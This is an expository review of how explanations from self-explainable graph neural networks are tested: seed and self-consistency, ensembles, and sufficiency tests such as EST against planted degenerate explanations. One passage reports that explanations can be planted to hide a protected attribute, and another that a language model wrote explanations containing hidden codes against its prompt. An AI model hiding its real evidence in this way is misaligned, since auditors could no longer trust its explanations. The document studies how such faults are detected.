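*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* compares trivial explanations with a stricter kind, the prime implicant explanation. This is a part of the graph that keeps the same label no matter which of the missing nodes and edges are restored, and that contains no smaller part with this property. A single edge of the triangle meets this definition for the rule "at least one edge" but not for "every node has an edge", because restoring the third node without its edges changes the answer to "no". The prime implicant explanation for the second rule needs two edges, so it differs between the two rules, unlike the trivial explanation.

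For rules of the form "the graph contains this shape", the trivial explanation of a "yes" is also a prime implicant explanation and has the highest possible Suf. But its Nec is zero if the graph contains a second, separate copy of the shape.

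## Whether the same model gives the same explanation twice

Another way to test an explanation is to produce a second one and compare the two. This requires no planted motif. Rerunning a trained network on the same graph reveals little. GSAT's gates are random only during training, so the trained network gives the same scores every time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating GNN explanations, uses such repeated runs to identify methods whose output varies by chance, and measures faithfulness separately.

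Tai, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues studied two harder tests in three linked papers. The first is to retrain the network from a different random start, and the second is to give a trained network its own explanation as input.

### Training the network again

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that self-explainable GNNs trained with different seeds give inconsistent explanations. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. The team measured the disagreement with the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which in its simplest form counts the edges that appear in only one of the two explanations. If one explanation contains edges A, B and C and another contains A, B and D, the distance is 2.

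The group's released program trains each network ten times on each of four datasets: BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity, Benzene and 3MR. The last two are sets of molecules whose labels depend on a particular kind of ring. An online summary of the group's second paper gives average distances between seeds. Nearly all of the summary's other figures match the tables in the third paper.

For SMGNN, the distance was 10.44 on BA-2Motifs, 16.06 on Benzene and 12.65 on Mutagenicity. For GSAT, it was 4.58, 6.93 and 10.08. Accuracy varied much less between seeds. On Mutagenicity, SMGNN scored 89.5% and GSAT 92.4%, each with a spread of about one point.

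SMGNN's agreement with the motif on BA-2Motifs was 99.32 out of 100. The distance between seeds can still be large, because motif agreement depends only on whether the motif's edges score higher than the others, and the scores of those other edges can vary between seeds.

Tai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that explanations include edges the answer doesn't need. If the penalty for long explanations is weak, training does little to lower the scores of irrelevant edges, and these scores differ between runs.

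The third paper gives two reasons why the penalty is often too weak. First, graphs differ from each other. Presumably, a penalty mild enough for graphs with many relevant edges lets irrelevant edges remain in graphs with few relevant ones. Second, developers choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on validation data, and a few extra edges may not reduce accuracy.

Methods that explain a finished model can also give different explanations from one run to the next. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) reran GNNExplainer on the Tree-Grid dataset and found an average distance of 4.39 between its top six edges in different runs. Training the explainer to match the model's internal representations reduced this to 2.13. Only the explainer's random initialization changed between these runs, whereas training a self-explainable GNN with a new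 seed changes the whole model. The evidence behind its answers may therefore change as well.

### Averaging over several models

Redundancy proved difficult to remove, so Tai and colleagues proposed the explanation ensemble, which combines the edge scores of several separately trained models. Suppose five models score an irrelevant edge at 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and all five score a relevant edge at about 0.9. The first model's scores don't distinguish the two edges, but the average scores do, at 0.44 for the irrelevant edge and about 0.9 for the relevant one.

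According to the summary, the ensemble roughly halved SMGNN's distances, from 10.44 to 4.99 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.06 to 8.55 on Benzene, and from 12.65 to 6.21 on Mutagenicity. On Benzene, motif agreement also rose from 84.38 to 91.38.

An ensemble of five models takes about 400% more computation than a single model. Tai, Zhou and colleagues note in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs* that an ensemble also can't be tested with Fid−, which needs a single explanation from a single model. They propose training one model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus.

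A more basic objection is that the average may not explain any of the five models. If a hospital uses one of them, and only that model relies on a particular edge, the edge will have a low average score even when it determined that model's answer. The ensemble is more useful to a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule cause mutations than to an auditor who has to explain one model's decision.

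### Giving the model its own explanation

The second paper asks whether a single trained model would choose the same edges again. The procedure has three steps:

1. The extractor scores the edges of the original graph.
2. The program weights the graph's edges by these scores.
3. The same extractor scores the edges of the weighted graph.

An explanation is self-consistent if the two sets of scores match. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing networks often fail this test. Most of the changes affect edges outside the known motif, while the scores of edges inside it stay fairly stable.

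Researchers have connected self-consistency to faithfulness through Fid−, a metric that tests the model on its explanation alone. A self-explainable GNN runs its extractor again during this test. If the extractor picks different edges this time, the classifier receives a different input and may change its answer.

Under the formulas in the third paper, self-consistency implies faithfulness. If the second set of scores equals the first, the classifier receives the same weighted graph both times and must give the same answer. Tai and colleagues' training method relies on this implication, but their project page says instead that faithfulness implies self-consistency. That doesn't hold in general, because a classifier can give the same answer for two different sets of scores.

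Faithfulness here means only sufficiency, however, and a network passes perfectly if it gives every edge a score of 1.

To improve self-consistency, they first train a network in the usual way. They then freeze the encoder, which computes the node vectors, and continue training the extractor and classifier with an extra term:

loss = usual loss + η × total absolute difference between the two sets of scores

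Here η sets the weight of the extra term. If three edges score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the first pass and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on the second, the difference is 0.3.

The table shows results before and after this fine-tuning. The distances between seeds come from the online summary, and the other figures come from the third paper. "Changed answers" is the percentage of graphs whose predicted class changes when the model receives only the explanation.

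| Network and dataset | Distance between seeds | Motif agreement | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, BA-2Motifs | 10.44 → 3.48 | 99.32 → 99.87 | 0.50% → 0.00% |
| SMGNN, Benzene | 16.06 → 7.19 | 84.38 → 90.07 | 2.07% → 0.97% |
| SMGNN, Mutagenicity | 12.65 → 2.51 | 98.12 → 98.30 | 1.72% → 0.61% |
| GSAT, Benzene | 6.93 → 2.32 | 90.66 → 92.80 | 1.80% → 0.74% |
| GSAT, Mutagenicity | 10.08 → 2.38 | 99.01 → 99.38 | 1.11% → 0.17% |

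Fine-tuning most clearly improves agreement between seeds, although it never compares one seed with another. This supports the idea that both problems come from irrelevant edges with loosely determined scores. The gains in sufficiency are small because at most about 2% of answers changed to begin with. Fine-tuning also works alongside the ensemble. With both, SMGNN's distance on Benzene fell to 4.14 and its motif agreement rose to 92.20.

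The method failed on Mutagenicity with GAT, which has no penalty for long explanations. After fine-tuning, GAT's average edge score rose from 0.89 to 0.9999, so it marked practically every edge as important, which is useless to a chemist. Motif agreement also fell from 91.71 to 81.79. Yet the explanations were almost perfect by the other two measures, since none of GAT's answers changed when it received its own explanation, and the distance between explanations from different seeds was only 0.04.

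The sigmoid function that produces the scores helps explain this. When its input drops from 5 to 4, the score falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, but a drop from 0 to −1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.27. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore easier to keep stable, and without a penalty they could all move to 1. Adding a size penalty raised GAT's motif agreement to 98.30 and lowered its average score to 0.10.

### Why some scores change

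In the third paper, from May 2026, Tai and colleagues examine why a model's scores change even though its weights are fixed. The extractor computes each edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes, and message passing has already mixed information from their neighbours into those vectors. On the second pass, the first scores weaken some of the messages, which changes the node vectors and therefore the scores.

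This explains why scores can change, but not why some stay the same. Tai and colleagues propose that a trained network treats edges in three ways:

- **Positive-signal edges** have something about them that the network has learned to score highly, whatever surrounds them.
- **Negative-signal edges** have something that the network has learned to score low.
- **Context-driven edges** have neither, so their scores depend mostly on the messages around them.

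They suggest that the signals come from stable features of an edge's end nodes. This is plausible for molecules, where atom types differ, but less convincing for BA-2Motifs, where all nodes normally have identical features and only their connections can distinguish the motif. A simpler possibility is that motif edges lie next to other motif edges, which also score highly, so the first pass barely weakens the messages between them.

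The evidence for the three-way split is indirect. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, Tai and colleagues correlated the change in each edge's score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. With a weak size penalty, the correlation was higher for edges outside the motif. As the penalty grew, the motif's edges also became sensitive to their surroundings. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the cause, because they infer the three groups from how the scores behave.

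Accuracy was about 95% to 97% with the weaker penalties, but it fell to about 93% at a penalty strength of 0.5 and to 81% at a strength of 1. Tai and colleagues think of the penalty as a budget for the total of all edge scores. A large budget leaves many irrelevant edges with unstable scores. A smaller budget forces the network to lower those scores, but if it is too small, even edges the network needs lose their high scores.

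They also derive a condition under which the scores stay within a budget K with probability at least q:

K ≥ P × μ_p + N × μ_n + C × [ μ_c + ½√(q/(1 − q)) ]

P, N and C are the numbers of positive-signal, negative-signal and context-driven edges, and each μ is the average score of that group. For q = 0.8, the square bracket equals μ_c + 1, which is at least as high as any edge can score. The condition therefore requires at least as much budget as it would take to give every context-driven edge a score of 1. The condition illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large a budget should be in practice.

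### Correcting the scores afterwards

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the explanation. Their method, self-denoising, lowers each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed:

corrected score = first score × (1 − η × |first score − second score|)

If the result is negative, the score becomes zero. η sets the strength of the correction, and values of 0.5 or 1 usually worked well. For example, if an edge scores 0.9 on the first pass and 0.5 on the second, the change is 0.4. With η = 1, the corrected score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. An edge that went from 0.8 to 0.78 would have a corrected score of 0.784 and move ahead of the first edge.

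The correction needs no retraining and adds only 4% to 6% to the computing time. It was tested with GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT on four datasets, using GIN as the underlying network, and improved motif agreement in all 16 combinations of method and dataset. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for GAT on Benzene, but many were tiny, such as GSAT's rise from 99.01 to 99.11 on Mutagenicity. Applying the correction before averaging an ensemble also gave better results than the ensemble alone.

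The effect on sufficiency was mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of changed answers rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. Tai and colleagues respond that this measure rewards redundant explanations, and that the corrected scores produce graphs unlike those the classifier trained on. They rely mainly on motif agreement, and report that their earlier work confirmed the motifs match what these networks use.

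The case for the correction is therefore stronger on plausibility than on faithfulness. Suppose the classifier multiplied a message by 0.9 to reach its answer. Showing 0.54 instead may help a chemist find the motif, but it misreports the weight the classifier used, even if the extractor would produce 0.5 the next time.

A variant of the method avoids this by training the classifier for ten more rounds on the corrected scores, which it then uses as weights. Accuracy improved in 15 of the 16 cases and stayed at 100% in the other, GSAT on BA-2Motifs. But retraining produces a new classifier, so the corrected scores don't explain the old one's answers.

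CAL is an exception for another reason. Its final answer comes from a classifier that receives the whole graph at test time, so lowering an edge's score doesn't necessarily remove that edge's evidence from the answer.

### When explanations are stable but wrong, or different but right

GAT's whole-molecule explanations were stable but uninformative. A stable explanation can also point to the wrong part of the graph. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs with red and blue nodes plus one green and one violet node. The label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor could count the colours, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if there are not. The classifier could then predict the label from the colour of the highlighted node alone.

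If the model then receives only the green node, with no red or blue nodes, it highlights green again and gives the same answer. This explanation is self-consistent even though the green node was irrelevant to the label. Under the same rule, the violet explanation would fail the self-consistency test, because a tie at zero also leads to green. The test can therefore catch some degenerate explanations and miss others from the same model.

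Averaging over seeds would not reliably help either. Azzolin and colleagues point out that an equally accurate network could swap the roles of green and violet. If half the models in an ensemble did so, the green and violet nodes would both average 0.5 in every graph. Those averages would be very stable, but users would learn nothing from them about the red and blue nodes that decided the answer.

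Two explanations can differ and both be right. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* notes that even prime implicant explanations are not unique, so one answer from one model can have several. Separately trained models may also rely on different evidence. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) calls this the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for many different models performing a task about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) looks separately at how such models differ in their weights, their predictions and the basis for their decisions, and finds no simple relationship between the three.

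The "house" motif shows how this could affect an ensemble. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, just as the whole house did. Suppose one model relies on the triangle and another on the square. The two shapes share one of the house's six edges. If each model gives its own shape's edges a score of 1 and all others 0, the shared edge averages 1 and the other five average 0.5. The ensemble would rank the shared edge first, although neither model could recognize a house from that edge alone.

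Deleting edges can help distinguish real differences between models from redundancy. A researcher could delete the edges that only one model highlights and run both models again. If only that model changes its answer, the two probably rely on different evidence, and averaging their importance scores would hide this difference. If neither changes its answer, the deleted edges were probably redundant, though each model might also have other evidence it can use instead.

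## Explanations planted to be false, and which tests caught them

A test may accept an explanation because the explanation is right or because the test is weak, so researchers need explanations whose quality they already know to compare tests fairly. Planted motifs don't fully meet this need, because a network may solve the task without using the motif. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues instead collected explanations they knew to be false and counted how many each test rejected. Most were degenerate explanations, which only encode the model's answer.

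### How a highlighted node can carry the answer

The simplest dataset has 5,000 random graphs with red, blue, green and violet nodes, as described in the previous section. The correct answer is "yes" if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and "no" otherwise. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, which have no edges. Because they appear in every graph, they give no information about the answer.

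A self-explainable GNN can still solve this task while highlighting only the green or the violet node. With three blue nodes and two red ones, it would work like this:

1. The extractor counts the colours in the whole graph and finds more blue than red.
2. It gives the violet node a score of 1 and every other node a score of 0. If red had been ahead or level, it would have given the 1 to the green node.
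3. The classifier receives only the violet node. It learned during training that violet goes with "yes" and green with "no", so it answers "yes".

The extractor has done all the classifying, and the classifier only decodes the result. Nobody has to design the code, because training rewards the two parts jointly for correct answers, however they produce them.

In the first step, the colour counts must reach the green and violet nodes, which have no neighbours to send them messages. This is possible in these experiments because each layer of the networks also gives every node a sum over the whole graph. With ordinary message passing alone, an unconnected node would get the same score in every graph, so this particular code would be impossible.

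### Why training can favour the code

Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an anchor set. An anchor set has one node for each possible label, and all of its nodes appear in every graph. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the correct label.
- The data contain an anchor set.
- The extractor is "hard", so it gives each node either the full score of 1 or the network's neutral value. The neutral value is 0 in SMGNN and CAL, and r in GSAT and its relatives.
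- At least one node has a score of 1.

Under these assumptions, some extractor can highlight only the anchor node for the correct label and, with a suitable classifier, still reach the lowest possible expected loss. This holds for GSAT, SMGNN, CAL, GMT-lin and LRI, which has the same training objective as GSAT.

In the proof for GSAT, the code always gives the right answer, so the prediction loss is zero. Only highlighted nodes add to the penalty, and one is the minimum, so no other explanation can have a lower penalty. In SMGNN, the penalty is proportional to the share of highlighted nodes, and one node is again the minimum. CAL has no size penalty, but the code brings all three parts of its loss to zero.

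A second theorem covers whole subgraphs, which no longer have to appear in every graph. If the uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the code's loss is no higher than the true explanation's. For example, in GSAT with r = 0.7, highlighting all 20 nodes of a true explanation adds 7.13 to the penalty before weighting, while highlighting a single uninformative node adds 0.357. Penalties meant to keep explanations short therefore favor the code during training.

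Both theorems show only that such a solution exists, and training may well find a different one. They also assume that the extractor is powerful enough to work out the correct label by itself. The proof for GSAT lets the classifier compare the two anchor nodes' scores directly, but training replaces the scores with random gates. If those gates were strictly on or off, with r = 0.7 the wrong anchor node's gate would also be open in 70% of training passes, and in those passes the classifier could not tell which node the extractor had selected. GSAT's smooth gates leave some difference between the two nodes, but the noise may still make the code harder to learn.

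The problem also arises when models classify individual nodes rather than whole graphs. Azzolin and colleagues describe a version in which each node's label depends on whether it has more red or blue neighbours. In a talk in May 2026, they said their findings carry over to graph transformers.

### A test that tries every kind of deletion

Most earlier tests of sufficiency make only one kind of change outside the explanation. The extension sufficiency test (EST) allows any combination of deleted nodes and edges, as long as the explanation itself stays whole:

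EST(R, G) = largest change in the model's output over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

Here R is the explanation and G is the original graph. A large value means the explanation is not sufficient. The test uses the largest change instead of the average, because an average could hide one decisive deletion among many harmless ones.

Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, and a network that follows the code exactly highlights green and answers "no". The older tests all accept this explanation:

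| Test | What the network receives | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | the green node alone | "no", since 0 and 0 is a tie | accepted |
| RFid− | all the nodes, with some edges missing | "no" | accepted |
| Suf, with swaps | the green node and the rest of another "no" graph | "no" | accepted |
| Fid+ | everything except the green node | undecided | accepted |
| EST | for example, the green node and the two blue ones | "yes" | rejected |

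The swap fails here because Azzolin and colleagues took the replacement from a graph with the same label. The rest of another "no" graph contains all of that graph's red and blue nodes, so there are still at least as many red nodes as blue ones.

Fid+ fails for a different reason. The classifier needs the green node because it has nothing to decode without it. No test of necessity can reliably expose a code like this, and combining Fid+ with Fid− doesn't help, since the green node passes both. The highlighted node is faithful to what the classifier does but not to how the whole network reached its answer.

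### How many false explanations each test rejected

Azzolin and colleagues showed that someone who controls the training can make a self-explainable GNN give false explanations of their choosing at nearly unchanged accuracy. They used such networks to build a benchmark from four datasets:

- **Coloured nodes.** The false explanation is the green or the violet node.
- **Sentences.** The task is to tell whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop, and the false explanation is one of the two.
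- **Molecules.** The task is to predict mutagenicity, and the false explanations are carbon or hydrogen atoms, which reveal little about the label.
- **Digits.** Each handwritten digit is a graph of small image patches, and the false explanations are patches of background.

Each test had up to 50 attempts per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any attempt changed the predicted class or left the network close to undecided. A necessity test rejected it if any attempt did not change the answer. The table shows the percentage of false explanations that each test rejected, as a range over three networks (GSAT, SMGNN and DIR).

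| Test | Coloured nodes | Sentences | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 8–51 | 21–70 | 65–93 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 4–14 | 70–75 | 99 |
| Suf, with swaps | 0–3 | 7–14 | 99 | 99 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 23–42 | 55–69 | 91–95 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 9–44 | 4–5 | 38–58 |
| RFid+ | | | 61–65 | 61–75 |
| Nec | | | 53–57 | 44–55 |
| EST | 48–49 | 49–62 | 94–97 | 100 |

The blank cells are for explanations that consist of a single unconnected node, where RFid+ and Nec have no edges to delete.

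The coloured nodes were the hardest dataset. RFid− and Suf rejected almost none of the false explanations for SMGNN and DIR, as the worked example would suggest, while EST rejected about half for all three networks. On the digits, several tests rejected nearly all the false explanations, so a researcher using only that dataset would have concluded that most of the tests work. On the molecules, Fid+ accepted about 95% of the false explanations.

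Counterfactual fidelity's rejection rate was one percentage point higher than EST's for GSAT on the coloured nodes, and Fid−'s was one point higher than EST's for DIR on the sentences. Both differences are well within the spread between training runs. The rules favour tests that make random changes, because these have 50 chances to find a problem, while Fid− and Fid+ have only one. But on the coloured nodes, the older tests gained little from extra attempts. With GSAT, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65% as the number of attempts grew, while the others levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

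Fid− did worse on the coloured nodes than expected from the code alone. If a network followed the code exactly, the violet node by itself would give a tie and the answer "no", so Fid− would reject every "yes" explanation, about half of the total. The trained networks had never received a graph with no red or blue nodes, and many of them apparently kept their answer. The results varied by about 20 points between training runs.

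### Why EST missed half of them

EST would reject nearly all the explanations in the coloured-node data if it checked every possible deletion. For a "yes" graph, it could delete all the blue nodes, and for a "no" graph, all the red ones. Checking every deletion takes too long, so the program instead keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges.

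Random deletions seldom overturn a large majority. If a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the network follows the code exactly, a single attempt has a 2.8% chance of changing the answer, and 50 attempts have about a 76% chance of changing it at least once. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, the chance over 50 attempts is only 0.2%. The false explanations that EST accepted were therefore probably mostly in graphs with a clear majority. A search that deleted one colour at a time would catch them quickly, but an auditor would first have to suspect that colour matters.

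The green node would pass even the exhaustive test as an explanation for a "no" graph that has no blue nodes, because no deletion can put blue ahead and change the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that exhaustive EST accepts every prime implicant explanation, and they leave open whether such explanations can be degenerate. The green node appears to be an example, since it keeps the answer the same whatever else is restored, and no smaller part of it would do so.

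### Tests that also reject good explanations

A test that rejected every explanation would score perfectly on the false ones, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to highlight all the evidence they needed, such as every blue node in a "yes" graph, or the whole digit and the patches around it. The percentages below are for these sufficient explanations, so lower is better.

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits |
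|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 1 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–1 | 1–15 |
| Suf, with swaps | 76–93 | 35–86 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 13–57 | 7–93 |
| EST | 1 | 1–7 |

Suf's 99% on the false digit explanations is much less impressive next to these figures. On the coloured nodes, Suf accepted nearly all the false explanations and rejected most of the good ones. This can happen because swapping may change the correct answer. Suppose a "yes" graph has three blue nodes, all highlighted, and two red ones. If the two red nodes are replaced with the 40 red nodes from a "yes" graph that also has 50 blue ones, the new graph has three blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the network is right to answer "no".

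EST rejected few of the good explanations, but like the older deletion tests, it may reject a good explanation only because the reduced graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than let a user trust a false one. That is reasonable for an audit, but it means that a high rejection rate on a new dataset is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that there is a code.

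EST also can't detect padding, since an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes. A low rejection rate should therefore be read alongside the size of the explanations.

### False explanations that look right

Most people would be suspicious of the planted explanations so far, since they wouldn't expect a comma to decide whether a review is positive. Azzolin and colleagues also planted false explanations that look correct. They coloured two corners of each digit image according to its class, as a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race. The networks then learned to highlight only the digit.

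The explanations matched the digit with F1 scores of about 99%. But when the researchers swapped the corner colours for those of another class, SMGNN's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1% and GSAT's from 99.9% to 3.4%. Accuracy also fell to about 9% when they blacked out the digit, so the networks needed both the digit and the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit.

These explanations would have scored almost perfectly in a comparison with the known motif. RFid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's, while EST rejected 51% and 54%. Fid− did almost as well as EST, with 51% and 45%. An auditor who suspected the corners could have found the problem much more directly by changing the corners' colours.

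### Networks that nobody manipulated

Degenerate explanations also appeared when Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs with their usual objectives, using settings that favour short explanations. The last column describes the example runs they present.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit and some background |
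| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common words |
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | one red or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet for "no", nothing for "yes" |

SMGNN's result on the digits is the clearest case. The model identified almost 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting the background, and its scores matched the digit slightly worse than random scores would (43, where 50 is random). EST had rejected at most 7% of the good explanations on this dataset, so unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain the 99.5% rejection rate.

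The contrast with GSAT does not show that GSAT's design is safer. For this experiment, Azzolin and colleagues made SMGNN's size penalty on the digits 100 times as strong as in their standard version, but left GSAT's settings unchanged. GSAT's explanations on the coloured nodes were also incomplete, because a single blue node is at least relevant but doesn't show that the network compared two counts.

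In the SMGNN run on the coloured nodes, the code was simpler than the one in the theorem, because the model highlighted something for "no" and nothing for "yes". Fid− rejected none of this run's "no" explanations, while EST rejected 99%.

DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, so the theorems do not cover it. It still kept punctuation as its explanation for the sentences when limited to 10% of the nodes. A developer may therefore cause the problem by setting the limit too low, because a network that cannot keep all the nodes it uses as evidence can still keep nodes that encode the answer.

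### Earlier cases in text and images

Researchers had found the same weakness in models that select words or pixels. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) studied text classifiers in which one network selects a few words, called a rationale, and another predicts the label from them. They pointed out that the selecting network could pick the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. They used the term degeneration for this failure, in which a short rationale is enough to predict the label but explains nothing.

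Their experiments on beer reviews include a likely example. An earlier method often selected colour words, such as "dark-brown" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks used some colour words to signal the positive label and others to signal the negative one. Colour can also be a real reason to like or dislike how a beer looks, so the example is not conclusive.

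For stronger evidence, they trained another network to predict the label from only the words that the rationale left out. This network should do badly if the rationale contained the important evidence. With one version of the selector, which received a predicted label as input, the leftover words gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% after removing words at random. The selector's rationales gave 87.0% accuracy even though it had removed less of the evidence than random selection did.

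Yu and colleagues responded by training the selector to make the leftover words as uninformative as possible. This lowered the accuracy of predictions from the leftover words to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationales fell only slightly, to 85.3%. Azzolin and colleagues object that this training also encourages a selector to include redundant or misleading evidence, and they take DIR's results as a sign that similar measures may not be enough for graphs.

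Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in images. A method called L2X selected a single pixel from each handwritten digit, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel. The pixel's position can identify the digit if the selector picks a different position for each one, whereas its colour alone can't distinguish ten digits. They prove that when the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as labels, a method of this kind that is penalised for selecting more pixels does best by selecting at most one. The theorem about anchor sets is similar, with distinctive nodes in place of pixel positions.

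To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden. EVAL-X was not trained with the selector, so it could not learn the code. Its accuracy on the single pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. When they trained a selector with a predictor that had been trained independently in the same way, the predictor's accuracy was 93.8% and EVAL-X's was 86.7%.

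They also found a less obvious failure, which can occur when a feature's only role is to determine which other features matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal result means that heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and pass only that image to the predictor. The predictor can then infer the result from the type of image, so troponin never appears in the explanation even though it affected every prediction.

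An independent evaluator is hard to use for counting tasks on graphs. Azzolin and colleagues note that it would train on contradictory examples, because deleting random red and blue nodes can change the correct answer. The method also has limits outside graphs. Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, prove that several existing scores, including EVAL-X, do not always rank explanations without a code above those with one. Their new score, STRIPE-X, does. They used it to find codes in explanations that a language model had written for a sentiment task, although their prompt had asked for explanations without codes.

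Sufficiency has a similar weakness when the explanation is a sentence. Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal state in words, and a second network tries to reconstruct the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can be entirely sufficient for the reconstruction and still say something false about the state.

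### Why a scorer that receives only edge types cannot use this code

The code works only if the green node scores 1 in a "no" graph and 0 in a "yes" graph. The node itself is the same in both, so the extractor needs information from the rest of the graph to score it.

The Graph Soft Counter's encoder has no such information, so an edge of a given kind has the same soft count whatever the answer. The soft counts therefore can't encode anything about the answer, and the counter has no classifier that could learn to decode them.

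This protection comes from the design, so it holds even if the training is dishonest. Someone who controlled the training could still choose misleading soft counts, for instance by giving very high values to edges that appear in every answer's subgraph. But those values would be the same in every trace, so the contrastive score would remove them. Anyone could also compare the printed values with the full table of 140 numbers.

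A scorer of this kind would assign one fixed number to each node colour. If negative numbers were allowed, +1 for blue and −1 for red would solve the task, since the total is positive exactly when there are more blue nodes than red. Green and violet could have any values, but they would add the same amount to every graph, so the totals would differ only because of the red and blue nodes.

The argument covers only the graph score, not the language model's text score. It also depends on a fixed rule for building the subgraph. If a trained network chose which facts to retrieve, it could learn to encode the answer in that choice, and the soft counts would add up that signal along with the evidence.

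## Graph scores that choose evidence for a language model

In many current systems, a trained graph module scores edges, triples or paths. A large language model receives the highest-scoring ones in its prompt (the text it is given) and writes the answer. The scores explain how the system selected its evidence. Whether they also explain the answer depends on what the language model does with that evidence.

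### Why graph modules moved to retrieval

Graphs of everyday facts have become less useful as language models have improved. In 2021, the Graph Soft Counter raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on OpenBookQA by over five points, to about 70%. *Question-guided Knowledge Graph Re-scoring and Injection for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the much larger FLAN-T5-XXL scored 89.4% without a graph after full training on the task. With a training method that needs less computation, it scored 88.6% alone and 90.0% with the paper's graph module, a gain of only 1.4 points. Today's leading models are far stronger than FLAN-T5-XXL, so a graph like ConceptNet probably adds even less on such questions.

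Graphs still help with facts that language models don't know. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a model's knowledge is frozen at training time and that its answers get worse on specialized or rarely discussed subjects. *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives accuracy figures for both kinds of subject:

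| Question | Language model alone | GNN alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which superclass does a drug belong to? | 3% | 84% | 86% |
| Which species does a protein come from? | 2% | 89% | 93% |
| Which language is a film in? | 81% | 83% | 93% |

The GNN alone was nearly as accurate for drugs and proteins as the GNN and language model together. The language model already knew most of the answers about films, so a correct answer there is much weaker evidence that the system used the graph.

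### How RSF-GLLM finds a path

*RSF-GLLM* (Bandyopadhyay and Muppidi, 2026) presents a system that separates searching for facts from writing the answer. Its example question is "What awards did the director of Inception win?" The system has to get from the film to Christopher Nolan, who is not named in the question, and then to his awards.

The graph module starts at the film and passes relevance scores along the edges, one step at a time. After each step, a small network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates the module's representation of the question, carrying information from one step to the next. A gate uses cues from the graph's structure to let scores pass through nodes such as Nolan, whose names don't resemble the question. The program then turns the path into text, and a language model fine-tuned on such paths writes the answer.

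Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RFKG-CoT*, use a simple form of this flow, without the gate or the sparsity penalty:

new score of entity j = sum over all entities i of [ old score of i × score of the relation from i to j ]

The film starts with a score of 1 and everything else with 0. Suppose that "directed by" scores 0.9 and "starring" 0.1 in the first step, and that "award won" scores 0.8 and "born in" 0.05 in the second. Then these invented scores flow through the graph as follows:

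| Path from Inception | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| directed by → Christopher Nolan → award won → Academy Award | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.720 |
| starring → Leonardo DiCaprio → award won → Academy Award | 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.080 |
| directed by → Christopher Nolan → born in → London | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |

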